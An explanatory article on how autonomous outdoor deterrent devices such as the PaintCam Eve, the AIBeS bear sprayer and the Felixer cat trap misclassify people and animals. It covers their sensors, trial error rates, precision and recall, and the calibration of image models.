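# Misclassification of people and animals by autonomous outdoor security systems with deterrent devices

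## What these systems are and the errors they can make

Autonomous outdoor security systems with deterrent devices monitor an area, classify whatever moves across it, and drive some of it away without waiting for a person to act. They may guard a front garden, an orchard, a building site or the edge of a village, and their deterrents may include a recorded voice, a strobe light, a jet of water, pepper spray or paintballs. Unlike a burglar alarm or a wildlife camera, which only sends a message, these systems act directly on the person or animal they detect, so a wrong classification can hurt that person or animal.

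The hardware varies a great deal, but the chain of steps is nearly always the same:

1. **Trigger.** A sensor, often one that reacts to moving heat, wakes the device.
2. **Detection.** Software finds a body in the picture and works out where it is.
3. **Classification.** The software assigns the body to a class, such as "person", "bear" or "known face".
4. **Decision.** The device compares the class, and the software's confidence in it, with rules that the owner or maker has set.
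5. **Warning.** A voice or light gives the body a chance to leave. Some devices omit this step.
6. **Discharge.** The device releases the deterrent.
7. **Record.** The device stores images and times, which people can review later.

Most sensor triggers are not caused by a target. In slides for the Digital Agency's *クマによる被害対策テクノロジーのご紹介* (2025), officials from Toyama Prefecture in Japan described heat-triggered cameras that e-mailed them pictures of possible bears. The great majority of those pictures showed something else. In an alert system, someone spends a few minutes deleting those e-mails. If the same system controlled a spray can, the classifier would have to stop every one of those triggers from setting it off, unless the maker had added an interlock, a separate condition that blocks discharge.

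### Why people want them

Bear attacks in Japan provide the strongest case for such devices. The Cabinet Secretariat's *クマ被害の現状と対策について* (2026), a briefing of 19 May, reports that bears injured or killed a record 238 people in fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026), including a record 13 deaths. The year before, bears hurt 85 people and killed three. Reported sightings outside Hokkaido, which does not publish a count, rose from 20,513 to 50,776. InternetUA's *Технології проти звірів* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports 62 people attacked and six killed in the first five months of the new fiscal year.

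A fixed device could have prevented only some of this harm. The July edition of the Cabinet Secretariat's *クマ被害の現状と対策について* (2026) lists the place and circumstances of those six deaths. Four happened in forest and two on farmland. Five of the victims were apparently gathering wild plants or bamboo shoots, and the sixth was cutting grass in a field. It is impractical to install a sprayer on every hillside where people pick bamboo shoots. The devices make more sense at orchards and village edges, where bears return to the same food.

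The main alternative there is to kill the animals. A revised law that eased the use of guns in built-up areas took effect in September 2025, according to Iwate Prefecture's *ツキノワグマ対策基本方針* (2025). The Ministry of the Environment's *緊急銃猟の実施状況* (2026) counted 55 emergency hunts that ended in gunfire by 9 January 2026. Trapping and hunting outside that procedure took far more bears. Yamagata Prefecture's *山形県ツキノワグマ管理計画（保護管理計画）の計画期間における状況変化について* (2026) shows 1,586 bears caught in fiscal 2025, against 250 the year before, and at most a handful released in any year. The prefecture's estimates of its whole bear population have ranged from 2,000 to 2,600. A device that frightens bears off would, if it works, spare some of them and save staff work. The Straits Times' *Japan deploys bear cameras in mountains as attacks surge* describes dozens of police, hunters and officials spending four days on one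 bear in the city of Utsunomiya.

Japan's Environment Ministry chose ten of 56 applications for trials of technology for dealing with bears in towns, with about 10 million yen for each, according to 日本時事新聞's *市街地のクマ対策、ドローンやAIカメラの実証に10件 56件から選定 環境省* (2026). Several companies want to mount deterrents on drones. *Drones vs. Bears* (McNabb, 2026) lists a Terra Drone aircraft that carries bear repellent and a Prodrone project for autonomous patrols with infrared detection, warning lights and sounds, and spray.

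Some homeowners want these systems because ordinary cameras record burglaries but do nothing to stop them.

### PaintCam Eve: fire at strangers, spare the household

The Slovenian company OZ-IT announced PaintCam Eve, a security camera with a built-in paintball gun, in April 2024 and showed it at the CES trade fair in January 2025. It targets people it does not recognise and is supposed to let residents, guests and pets pass unharmed.

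*Paintball Shooting Security Camera Targets and Fires Pellets at Intruders* (Shandil, 2025) describes the sequence the company presented at the fair. The owner marks out a warning zone and an action zone. When an unfamiliar face approaches the warning zone, the camera issues a warning and starts a countdown. If the person does not retreat, it can fire paintballs or tear gas projectiles. In the promotional video, as recounted in Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera*, a stranger gets five seconds before the camera automatically shoots him in the chest. Owners can also choose a manual mode, and the company says the camera leaves the decision to them when an unknown face appears beside a known one.

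On its sales page for *Eve*, PaintCam claims a range of 98 feet (about 30 metres), image and sound analysis that can tell a niece coming home from school from an intruder, and laser targeting so precise that no paintballs are wasted on innocent passers-by. The last claim confuses aiming with identification. A laser helps the gun hit the target the software has selected, but it doesn't make the selection more accurate. If the software mistakes a passer-by for an intruder, precise aim makes the gun more likely to hit that person.

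The promised ability to tell friend from foe also depends on the model. According to Popular Science, only the top version, Eve Pro, has face recognition. The middle version adds animal detection, and the basic one offers "smart security" and a switch in the app. Uncrate's *PaintCam Eve Paintball Security System* describes the same three tiers. The owner of a basic Eve therefore seems able to protect family members only by remembering to turn the gun off.

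All of this information comes from the maker, OZ-IT, which gives no error rates. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how often Eve confuses a resident with a stranger or a dog with a person. Kicktraq's *PaintCam makes its mark with paintball-firing security camera* said at the launch that the discussion did not seem to include the chance of firing at the wrong target. The company says the software improves with every face, pet and car that passes. If so, a test of a new unit would not establish how the same unit behaves a year later.

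Eve has probably not reached customers. The project met its Kickstarter goal, and PaintCam then moved to Indiegogo, where its page shows a total of $86,247 from 60 backers. Most of that, $79,666 from 57 backers, had come in on another platform by 7 June 2024. Prices ranged from €1,290 for the basic model to €1,940 for the Pro. The page listed an estimated delivery date of December 2024 but labelled the product a "Prototype", which on Indiegogo means a working demonstration, not a final product. Shandil reported an expected shipping date of early 2025. In November 2026 the company was still asking visitors to its sales page to back the project.

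### AIBeS: spray bears, spare people

In AIBeS, short for "AI Bear Spray", the animal is the target and every person is a non-target. Its developer is Hyke, a company in Asahikawa, Hokkaido, that sells networked wildlife cameras. Hyke (2026) announced a field trial with Gifu University and the city of Hida, in central Japan, starting on 29 April 2026.

Jiji Press' *Japan Testing AI-Powered System to Automatically Repel Bears* describes a system in which a thermal or other sensor detects an animal and starts a camera. Software analyses the footage, and if it identifies a bear, the device discharges ordinary commercial bear spray. Sound and flashing lights had been the usual deterrents, but some bears may have grown used to them, so the developer turned to spray. The hope is that a bear sprayed in an orchard will learn to treat the orchard as dangerous.

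According to Hyke, classification happens in its cloud service rather than in the device, which matters for timing. The camera sends its picture to the service, which identifies species such as bear, wild boar and deer, and notifies subscribers by app, e-mail or chat. If preset conditions are met, the service also sends a command to the sprayer. The notifications reach officials, but neither Hyke nor Jiji Press describes any warning to anyone in front of the nozzle.

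The distances leave little time for a command to come back to the device. Jiji Press' *ＡＩでクマ検知、２４時間自動で撃退＝スプレー噴射、効果を検証*, the fuller Japanese report, says the system can recognise a bear about 15 metres away at night and the spray reaches 5 to 10 metres. A bear walking towards the device at an assumed 1.5 metres per second covers the gap between 15 and 10 metres in a little over three seconds. If the command arrives before then, the spray falls short, and if it arrives much later, the bear may have gone or something else may be standing there. The delay can be longer at remote sites. In a later trial of bear alerts in Hokkaido, which used eight Hyke cameras and no spray, the cameras outside mobile coverage could send pictures by satellite only once every two hours, according to Mynavi News' *KDDI、IoTとStarlinkでクマ出没を自治体に通知しドローンが飛行する実証に成功* (2026). Pictures sent that rarely can still alert a town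 hall to a bear in the area, but they can't be used to aim a spray at it.

The most important safety claim for AIBeS comes from Gifu Prefecture's *ツキノワグマ対策の先端技術研修会を初開催します* (2026), an invitation to a demonstration at a Hida orchard. It states that the AI distinguishes bears from people with high accuracy and so prevents people from being sprayed by accident. It gives no accuracy figure, does not say how many people were photographed, and does not describe a test.

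According to Hyke's plan, the trial was meant to measure the false positive rate and the delay in detection, and separately the rates of malfunctions and failed activations. Gifu University designs the evaluation and analyses the data, which makes the work more independent than anything done on PaintCam Eve, though not completely independent, since Hyke collects the logs and does the first sorting. Research on the effect on bears is at an earlier stage. The partners set out to study *how* to evaluate it, using measures such as how close bears come and how long they stay.

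In June 2026 the prototype was installed at two sites, with more planned, and the trial was due to end in September. The published accounts of it contain no error rates. Hyke hopes to sell AIBeS to local governments across Japan. Its president, Yuta Hayakawa, argues that people cannot realistically keep watch 24 hours a day and should leave it to machines. Junji Moribe, the Gifu University researcher who leads the work, was more reserved, calling it an important first step towards automation and one method among several.

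### The kinds of error

The two systems can make the same mistake with opposite results.

The software may label an animal as a person. Eve would then treat a large dog in the dark as a stranger who is ignoring the countdown, and fire at it. A spoken warning does not protect an animal or a small child. If AIBeS mislabels a bear in the same way, it does not spray, and the bear walks into the orchard.

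The software can also label a person as an animal. Eve would probably ignore a burglar mislabelled this way, but its promotional video also offers protection from unwanted animals, and if an owner used it for that, it could shoot a crouching neighbour. For AIBeS this is the worst error, because it could spray bear spray in the face of an orchard worker bending under a tree at dusk. The Straits Times reported that an accidental discharge of bear spray in a Nagoya post office sent five people to hospital for treatment.

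Mistaking one species for another seems minor by comparison. If a system mistakes a boar or deer for a bear and sprays it, the animal suffers needlessly, but many farmers would not mind because boar and deer also eat crops. The error matters more when the animal is a pet or belongs to a protected species.

Only Eve can treat a permitted person as an intruder, because AIBeS has no class of people it is supposed to spray. Eve's camera may fail to match a registered face because of a hat or poor light, an error that better software could reduce. Eve may also fire at someone the owner never registered, such as a delivery driver, a new babysitter or a neighbour returning a ladder. Even software that recognised unfamiliar faces perfectly would not prevent this, because the owner wants to repel people with bad intent and the camera can detect only that a face is unfamiliar.

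The remaining error is the missed target, which can result from a failure at any point in the chain. The sensor may not trigger, the classifier may pick the wrong label, the network may drop the command, or the spray can may be empty. The farmer sees the same result each time, such as a bear in the orchard, but an engineer needs to know which part failed. Hyke's plan therefore counts failed activations separately from recognition errors.

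A false discharge can also happen when the system labels everything correctly. Spray aimed at a bear may drift onto a person behind it, and a valve may open without a command.

### Counting the errors

Makers often quote a single "accuracy" figure, which leaves out most of what a buyer or neighbour needs to know about a device with a deterrent. The following invented numbers describe one season at an orchard with a bear sprayer. People and animals pass the device 1,000 times, and it sprays whenever its software labels one of them a bear.

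| What passed | Sprayed | Not sprayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears (targets) | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| People | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Deer, boar, dogs and other animals | 27 | 653 | 680 |
| All passes | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real targets that the device recognises. If it recognises 18 of 20 bears, its recall is 90%.

*Precision* is the share of the system's "target" decisions that are right. The system made 48 such decisions. Of these, 18 concerned bears and the other 30 led to discharges that hit something else, so precision is 18 / 48 = 37.5%.

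The *false-discharge rate* is the share of non-target passes that end in a discharge. Here it is 30 / 980, or about 3.1%. Calculating it separately for each kind of non-target is useful. For people alone, it is 3 / 300, or 1%. Even this small percentage represents three people with pepper spray in their eyes.

Overall accuracy is 96.8%, or 968 correct outcomes out of 1,000, but a broken device that never sprayed would score 98% because bears are so rare. Rarity also lowers precision. If 200 bears had come instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, the same device would have sprayed 180 of them, for a precision of 180 / 210, or 86%.

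The Hokkaido Regional Development Bureau's *クマアラートシステム* describes a park camera system that sends alerts but has no deterrent. It reports 98.9% accuracy in identifying brown bears, and staff who used to check more than 500 pictures a day now check about 30. The bureau adds that if two cameras photograph a bear, the chance of noticing it is 99.99%. That figure follows from treating 98.9% as recall and multiplying the two chances of a miss (0.011 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00012), which is valid only if the misses are independent. Two cameras photographing the same wet bear in the same fog will tend to miss it together. The bureau concluded that the park could not yet rely on the system alone, because the park must not miss any bear.

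Mynavi News reports the telecoms company KDDI as saying that, across about 11,600 pictures from the Hokkaido trial with Hyke's cameras, the AI identified bears without confusing them with deer, boar or other animals. Taken at face value, this suggests good precision. But the report does not state how many pictures showed bears, how many bears the software missed, or whether any person walked past a camera, so readers cannot calculate the recall or the rate at which a sprayer using the same software would hit people.

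## Classifying by heat, size, shape and movement

Analysing video all night can take more power than a small solar panel supplies, so many outdoor devices, including AIBeS, use a simpler sensor to wake the camera. Some devices also use simple sensors to classify what they detect. These sensors measure heat, speed or distance rather than species, so the designer has to choose a property that usually differs between targets and non-targets, such as height or pace. The device makes mistakes when targets and non-targets overlap in that property.

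### Passive infrared

Every warm body gives off infrared radiation. A passive infrared sensor, the part that triggers most wildlife cameras and automatic porch lights, emits nothing itself and responds to changes in the radiation that reaches it. The usual design has two heat-sensitive elements wired so that their signals cancel out. If the whole scene warms slowly, as it does after sunrise, both elements change together and the output stays near zero. A moulded lens splits the view into zones. When a warm body crosses from one zone to the next, it heats first one element and then the other. This makes the output swing up and down, and a large enough swing triggers the device.

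The size of the swing depends on how much warmer the body is than its background, how much of a zone it fills and how fast it crosses, so people and animals can produce similar swings. A dog half a metre tall at 3 metres fills about as much of the view's height as a 1.7-metre adult at 10 metres. Thick fur and winter coats both hide heat. On a hot afternoon, when the ground is as warm as skin, a person quite close to the sensor may barely register. Some indoor burglar alarms avoid reacting to pets by ignoring the lowest zones, but outdoors a cat on top of a wall or a dog on a slope can appear in higher zones.

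Passive infrared sensors also trigger when no person or animal is present, because sun-warmed leaves moving against a cool background create a changing pattern of heat. Nichols, Ross and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of Systematic Versus Strategically-Placed Camera Traps for Monitoring Feral Cats*, ran commercial wildlife cameras for 21 days at each of two sites in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand. False triggers accounted for 36,143 of 61,416 images (59%) at the first site, a farm with patches of native forest, and 56,664 of 87,709 (65%) at the second, where they used a different make of camera. The researchers had already tried to reduce false triggers by facing the cameras south, away from moving light, and clearing vegetation from the view where necessary.

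These are counts of images, and the cameras took three at each trigger. Dividing by three and by the number of nights the cameras worked gives an estimate of roughly 15 false triggers per camera per day at the first site and 16 at the second. The estimate is uncertain because an animal may have walked out of view before the third image of a burst. Livestock made up another 31% of the images at the first site. Feral cats, the subject of the study, could have appeared in at most about 5% of the images at the first site and 4% at the second.

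Passive infrared therefore works well as a cheap way to wake a device, but it tells the device very little about what woke it.

### Radar

A radar unit sends out radio waves and compares the echo with what it sent. If a body moves towards the unit or away from it, the echo comes back at a slightly different frequency. The size of this Doppler shift is

f = 2v / λ

where v is the body's speed along the line to the radar and λ is the wavelength. At 24 gigahertz, a common frequency for small motion sensors, the wavelength is 12.5 millimetres, so a person walking straight towards the radar at 1.5 metres per second shifts the echo by 240 hertz. A deer walking at the same speed shifts it by the same amount.

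When a person or animal walks, the trunk moves at a steady speed, while each foot stops on the ground and then swings forward at up to about three times that speed. The echo therefore contains smaller signals spread around the main one, and the spread widens and narrows with every step. Engineers call this pattern micro-Doppler. A person produces it with two legs and two swinging arms, and a deer with four legs that follow a different rhythm. Software can learn to distinguish the two patterns, including in the dark and in fog, where cameras work less well.

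The difference shrinks in some ordinary situations. Radar detects Doppler shift only from movement towards or away from it, so someone walking at 60 degrees to that line produces half the shift, and someone walking straight across the beam produces almost none. A person pushing a wheelbarrow does not swing their arms, a person crawling under a fence uses four limbs, and a person with a dog on a lead produces an echo containing both patterns. Radar accuracy figures depend on how many such cases the test included, and the easiest test a maker could choose would use adults walking one at a time towards the unit across open ground.

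### Laser ranging

A laser rangefinder sends out infrared light and times the reflection. The round trip to an object 4 metres away takes about 27 billionths of a second. One beam gives the distance to one point. Several beams at different heights, or one beam that sweeps, give a rough outline of the body, including its height, its length and any gap beneath it. If a body crosses two beams a known distance apart, the time between the crossings gives its speed.

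Unlike passive infrared, a laser doesn't depend on the body being warmer than the background. It also measures size directly, so a nearby dog doesn't resemble a distant adult. But a person's outline changes with posture, and on hands and knees it is long and low with a gap underneath, much like a large dog's. Tall grass, rocks and sloping ground also reflect the beam.

### The Felixer's four beams

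Trials of an Australian device called the Felixer show how well a machine can identify animals by outline and speed. The Felixer squirts poison gel onto feral cats and foxes, which swallow it when they groom themselves. It is used for lethal pest control, not security, but it follows the same steps from trigger to discharge without human involvement, and its errors are unusually well measured. It photographs whatever breaks a beam and logs the timing of each beam to the millisecond, so researchers can look up which rule failed. It also has a silent, photo-only mode in which it records what it would have done but cannot fire.

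Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"*, describe an early version. Four laser rangefinders point across the path of a passing animal. The left and right beams are activation beams, which a target must break. The top and bottom beams are blocking beams, which can stop the device from firing. The designers defined a target as a body between 230 and 460 millimetres high and more than 250 millimetres long, with a gap of more than 60 millimetres under the belly. The device checks this as follows:

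- The body has to break the left and right beams at the same time. A rat is too low to reach them, and a very small cat is too short to span both.
- It must not break the top beam, 46 centimetres above the ground. This rules out anyone standing up, as well as cattle and most large dogs. After such a break the device shuts down for about 60 seconds, in case a tall animal then crouches under the beam.
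- The bottom beam has to pass beneath the belly. Possums, wombats and koalas have shorter legs than cats, so their bodies should block it.
- The timing has to fit a cat's walk. Most cats and foxes took between 250 and 600 milliseconds to get from the first activation beam to the second.
- Both activation beams have to meet the body at nearly the same distance, within 300 millimetres. The animal is then side-on, and the gel lands on its flank.

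The device does all of this itself. It needs 150 milliseconds to qualify a target and less than 40 to trigger. The gel travels at 60 metres per second, so it covers the maximum range of 4 metres in another 67 milliseconds and hits a cat about a quarter of a second after the process starts. AIBeS is much slower because it has to wait for a reply from a cloud service.

The price of this speed is that the rules describe a moving shape, and any animal with that shape is a target.

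### People, dogs and crouching kangaroos

Read and colleagues tested the rules at five sites in South Australia, with four Felixers at each for 50 to 120 days. The team ran the devices in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before arming them, and never armed those on Kangaroo Island. The devices logged 1,335 triggers. They classified 82% of 66 cat passes and all five fox passes as targets, but none of the 269 people or 226 vehicles.

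The result for people, zero errors in 269 passes, is good but covers a narrow range of behaviour. Even if all the passes had been independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Most of the sites were remote from public access, and the paper's ethics statement refers to consenting team members, so the people were probably adults walking upright. An upright adult breaks the top beam at about knee height, so the system can recognise one without sophisticated classification. A crawling baby might pass below that beam, with a gap under its belly, and the paper reports no test of this. Its safety case relies partly on keeping the devices away from young children.

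Animals that are low to the ground can be mistaken for targets. Two of 25 dogs were misclassified this way. One was a pug whose proportions were close enough to a cat's to satisfy the rules, and the other was a larger dog that crouched below the top beam. Kangaroos crouching below the beam also accounted for some of the eight errors in 189 kangaroo passes. Poultry had the highest error rate, with 11 errors in 62 passes.

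The Felixer wrongly identified tammar wallabies, a small kangaroo species, as targets in 21 of 218 passes, mostly at one badly prepared site. A rock at the far end of the detection area blocked the bottom beam there, so the device could no longer use it to rule out animals with short legs or low-slung bodies. At another location, the bottom beam hit sloping ground and the device missed five cats. Both problems came from the setup rather than the classifier, so whoever installs a device like this in a garden or orchard affects how accurately it classifies. The Felixer missed seven other cats, six because they walked past at too sharp an angle and one because it was too small.

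Read and colleagues call the rate of false positives low, and it was low as a share of all non-target passes, at about 3%. Precision looks much worse, at 58%, because the devices made 59 correct target decisions (54 cats and five foxes) and 42 wrong ones about poultry, wallabies, kangaroos and dogs. The team lowered this figure by deliberately testing chickens, turkeys and a co-author's dogs on Kangaroo Island, but excluding all poultry and dogs raises it to only 67%.

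John Read, the lead author, also heads the company that is developing and selling the Felixer, and he co-authored two of the later trials. The logs and detailed accounts of individual failures make the results easier to trust than a manufacturer's unsupported accuracy claim, but the results are not fully independent.

### Quolls and devils

Quolls are a harder test for the Felixer because they resemble cats. They are spotted, meat-eating native marsupials, some about as heavy as a cat, and several species are threatened. *Felixer™ feral cat grooming trap trials in the presence of northern quolls* (Dunlop, Birch and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of three unarmed Felixers at two sites in the Pilbara, in the north of Western Australia, between April 2018 and January 2019. The devices were on their "conservative" setting, which applies stricter rules. Northern quolls accounted for 226 of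 the 1,305 triggers. The Felixers did not classify any quoll or other non-target as a target, but they recognised only 11 of 25 cat passes.

About 27% of the Pilbara images showed no animal, because vegetation had moved or something had passed too quickly. That is less than half the share of false triggers in New Zealand, although the sites and counting methods differ too much for a strict comparison.

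The northern quolls were safe because they are small, and in 99% of their passes they crossed only the bottom beam. One euro, a stocky kangaroo, came closer to being misclassified. It broke both activation beams in the right arrangement, but one beam hit its head and the other its flank, at distances too different for an animal standing side-on. The Felixer rejected the euro and one cat for this reason.

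Tasmania has a wider range of cat-sized carnivores. For *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (2022), Rickards, Read and colleagues ran unarmed Felixers there at nine field sites and two wildlife sanctuaries, and added data from a reserve in New South Wales. After they removed triggers caused by people and vehicles, 4,376 passes by identifiable animals remained. The study therefore provides no evidence about people.

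| Animal | Passes | Classified as target |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.10% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.66% |
| Tasmanian pademelon (a small wallaby) | 329 | 1.82% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% (one pass) |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

The Felixer classified feral cats as targets 48.11% of the time, though the paper's discussion gives 46.8%. It was about half as likely to classify a Tasmanian devil as a target. If devils, which are endangered, passed a Felixer twice as often as cats did, around half of its discharges would hit devils.

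Rickards and colleagues used the photographs to explain the difference. Eastern quolls are so small that they probably broke the bottom beam and only one of the activation beams. Spotted-tailed quolls weigh about as much as cats but have shorter legs, so their trunks block the bottom beam for longer than the rule allowed by this stage, which was about the time a walking cat's legs take to pass. Most of the quolls were also running, with their legs bunched together or stretched out off the ground, while most of the cats were walking. Devils are close to cats in body shape, size and gait. A rangefinder doesn't record the heavy head or black coat that would identify a devil in a good photograph.

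The wombat errors are puzzling because the bottom beam was meant to exclude animals like wombats. Three errors in 25 passes are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%, so the finding justifies little beyond collecting more data. The devil result is much firmer, although many of the passes came from captive animals that walked past repeatedly. Results were slightly worse for young devils than for adults, but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter biologically.

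Nearly all of the Tasmanian data come from the Felixer's less cautious setting, which Rickards and colleagues call "aggressive". They tried the conservative setting for only one week and recorded too few passes to analyse separately. The data therefore don't show whether the conservative setting would spare the devils, and a trial in Western Australia provides only indirect evidence.

### What caution costs

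*Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) reports on three years of work in the jarrah forests of south-western Australia. The trial used two settings, in photo-only mode and with poison. The conservative setting adds checks on an animal's height, speed and leg movement. The "standard" setting uses looser rules to catch more cats.

Overall, the conservative setting made one error in 4,296 passes by identifiable non-target animals, and the standard setting made 28 in 3,733. These totals slightly overstate the conservative setting's advantage, because they include 793 passes by numbats, small striped marsupials that the team tested in a pen at Perth Zoo, and because some of the standard-setting devices stood beside thickets full of tammar wallabies. Comparing results for the same species partly corrects for this.

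| Animal | Conservative: classified as target | Standard: classified as target |
|---|---|---|
| Woylie (a small kangaroo-like marsupial) | 0 of 933 | 18 of 1,697 |
| Tammar wallaby | 1 of 608 | 4 of 238 |
| Western grey kangaroo | 0 of 160 | 5 of 148 |
| Western quoll | 0 of 178 | 0 of 325 |
| Feral cat, device unarmed | 13 of 25 | 11 of 17 |
| Feral cat, device armed | 25 of 80 | 5 of 12 |

The stricter rules clearly protected native animals, though their effect on how many cats the devices missed is less certain. Armed devices recognised 31% of cat passes on the conservative setting and 42% on the standard one, but the standard figure is based on only 12 passes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

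On the standard setting, the armed devices selected five cats, 14 foxes and seven native animals, compared with 25 cats, about 40 foxes and no native animals on the conservative setting. Cats were as rare as bears in the orchard example, at about 1% of everything that broke a beam, so a small rise in errors per passing woylie or kangaroo was enough to make wrong decisions about cats outnumber right ones.

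The logs also record which rules stopped the Felixer from recognising cats. In 19% of 134 cat passes, the bottom beam did not register the pattern of crossing legs that the software by then required. In another 11% the cat moved too fast, in 9% it broke only one of the side beams, and in 8% it moved too slowly.

The Felixer's minimum speed setting exists mainly to keep grazing kangaroos from setting the device off, but it also excludes any cat that stops to look at it. At the first site this caused nine misses, 45% of the total there. Wayne and colleagues suspected that their monitoring cameras, which stood close by, had distracted the cats. After they moved the cameras further away and hid the Felixers better, slowness caused only two of the next 60 misses.

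The Felixers recognised a larger share of cat passes when they were unarmed. Both modes used the same rules, so the difference probably comes from which cats remained to be counted. An unarmed device can record the same relaxed cat walking past side-on many times, and each pass counts as a success, whereas an armed device records such a cat only once. Cats that approach at an angle or hesitate keep coming back, which lowers the armed device's rate. A trial with unarmed devices may therefore overstate the recall of armed ones.

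A trial on farms around the Dryandra woodland, also in Western Australia, had a similar outcome. PHCC (2023), a regional conservation body, reports that Felixers on the conservative setting recognised 42% of cat passes and did not target any dog, person or vehicle, or any of the 18 native bird and eight native mammal species. The result for dogs is better than Read and colleagues' two errors in 25, which is consistent with the device using stricter rules.

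### Errors over many passes

The largest of these trials took place in the Strzelecki Desert, in Sturt National Park. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* describes three periods of use spread over 30 months, with up to nine devices at a time. The devices fired at 292 of the 1,144 cats that passed in front of them (26%), with rates ranging from 20.3% to 43.9%. The other cats did not meet the criteria for firing. Target specificity was 99.93% across 17,425 interactions with moving animals and objects. If that means the share of interactions without a wrong target decision, the devices made about a dozen errors, and about 96% of their decisions to fire were right.

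This is almost the reverse of the first South Australian trial, where the device recognised four in five cats but got 42 of its 101 target decisions wrong. The software, sites and mix of animals had all changed since that trial, and Read and colleagues had warned that results from later algorithms would not be directly comparable with theirs. Still, the later results are consistent with the makers giving up a good deal of recall to avoid hitting the wrong animal.

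That trade-off is reasonable for pest control, because a missed cat often comes back. If a device recognises a target with probability p on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance that it acts at least once in n passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 31% per pass, four passes give a 77% chance. The real figure is lower, since a cat that walks past at a bad angle tends to do so again. In the three conservative-setting trials in the jarrah forest, the armed Felixers eventually targeted between a third and two thirds of the individual cats they detected.

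The same formula applies to any non-target that passes often. A devil with a 23% risk per pass has a 65% chance of at least one discharge in four passes. For a security device, the obvious example is a member of the household. Suppose a device misclassified people at the Strzelecki rate of 0.07%, and people used the garden path in front of it ten times a day. It would discharge at one of them two or three times a year. The rate comes from desert wildlife and doesn't measure how often a real product misclassifies people, but the example shows that a specificity of 99.93% may not be good enough beside a front door.

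The devices missed some targets for reasons unrelated to classification. In the jarrah forest, flat batteries, software faults, mechanical failures and human error put the Felixers out of action on 9% of nights and impaired them on another 2%, and the team lost 13% of its chances to target a cat. Frequent technical faults also took up staff time in the Strzelecki trial.

### Adding a camera to the lasers

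Many of the remaining errors come from using speed and outline to identify species. The newest Felixer that Wayne and colleagues describe, version 3.2, adds image recognition to the lasers. John Read, the device's developer, told them that the upgrade had fixed the misses caused by slow-moving cats. This is plausible, because a device that can recognise a kangaroo in a picture no longer needs a speed limit to protect it. But their report gives no data for the claim, and all of their own trials used version 3.1, which has no image recognition.

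Rickards and colleagues expect cameras to help with both kinds of error and want the new version tested on devils before anyone relies on it. How the makers combine the two systems will matter as much as the image model's accuracy. If the device fires only when both the lasers and the camera identify a cat, it will hit a devil only when both are wrong. If the makers use the camera as a reason to loosen the laser rules, the device will hit more cats, but the speed limit will no longer protect a kangaroo that the image model mistakes for a cat.

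## Classifying with trained image models

A camera can record details that the Felixer's lasers miss, such as a devil's heavy head or a person's face. Outdoor systems that use these details nearly always rely on a trained model. Its developers collect thousands of pictures, label the animals and people in them, and have a computer adjust the model until its answers match the labels. Such a model can distinguish two animals with the same outline. But it doesn't follow written rules about height and speed that someone could look up, and its answers are dependable only for bodies and scenes like those in the training pictures.

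### From picture to labelled box

An object detector is a model that locates things in a picture and names them. Designs differ, but most work roughly like this:

1. **Resizing.** The software scales the picture to a fixed size, often 640 × 640 pixels and sometimes only 224 × 224 on a small device.
2. **Feature extraction.** Layers of arithmetic turn the pixels into patterns, from edges and textures up to shapes such as ears and legs.
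3. **Candidate boxes.** At thousands of positions the model proposes a rectangle and gives it a score for each class, perhaps 0.91 for "bear" and 0.12 for "dog".
4. **Thresholding.** The software throws away every box whose best score is below the threshold.
5. **Merging.** Several boxes usually cover the same animal, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Engineers call this non-maximum suppression.

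Thresholding removes many detections. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) lowered a person detector's threshold to 0.001 because a normal setting would have removed the weak detections it studied. In a working device, a person who scores just below the threshold is missing from the output, and the device behaves as if nobody were there. Merging detections can also lose people, for instance when two stand close together.

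With video, the software can compare successive frames. *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (Temesgen, Jerez and colleagues, 2025) describes a farm drone that chases deer. It links detection boxes that overlap from one frame to the next and ignores detections in areas that existing maps mark as hidden or unobservable. Linking detections this way can filter out a mistake that lasts a single frame, but it helps less when the mistake persists, as it might with a gardener who stays bent over for five minutes.

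Some systems use two models: a general detector finds anything that looks like an animal, and a classifier then identifies the species from a cropped image of it. A single-stage detector does both at once, which is faster.

At night the picture is usually infrared, from either a near-infrared or a thermal camera. A near-infrared camera lights the scene with a lamp that people can't see and records the reflection as a grey picture with little colour information. A thermal camera records the heat that bodies give off, so it needs no lamp, but markings and most facial detail disappear. The detector processes both kinds of picture in the same way, as grids of numbers. However, a model trained only on colour photographs will do badly on thermal pictures, because a warm face against a cold lawn looks very different from a face photographed in daylight.

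### Why a score is not a probability

A score of 0.91 for "bear" looks like a 91% chance that the animal is a bear. Usually nobody has checked that it is.

Many classifiers produce their scores with a formula called softmax. The model first gives each class a raw number z, which can be any size, and softmax converts these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

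T, the "temperature", is normally 1. If the raw numbers are 4 for bear, 2 for dog and 1 for person, the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that such scores obey the basic rules of probability but are not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. The scores must add up to 1 across the classes the model knows, even if a goat walks past and there is no goat class.

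A model is *calibrated* when its scores match how often its labels are correct, so that about 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct labels. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band, is the expected calibration error.

In *Beyond accuracy* (2023), Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues trained five kinds of model on European wildlife pictures and tested them on three separate collections. The models were mostly overconfident. On pictures from Portugal, the best model had a calibration error of 2.37%, compared with 34.27% for MobileNetV3, the only one light enough to run inside a camera.

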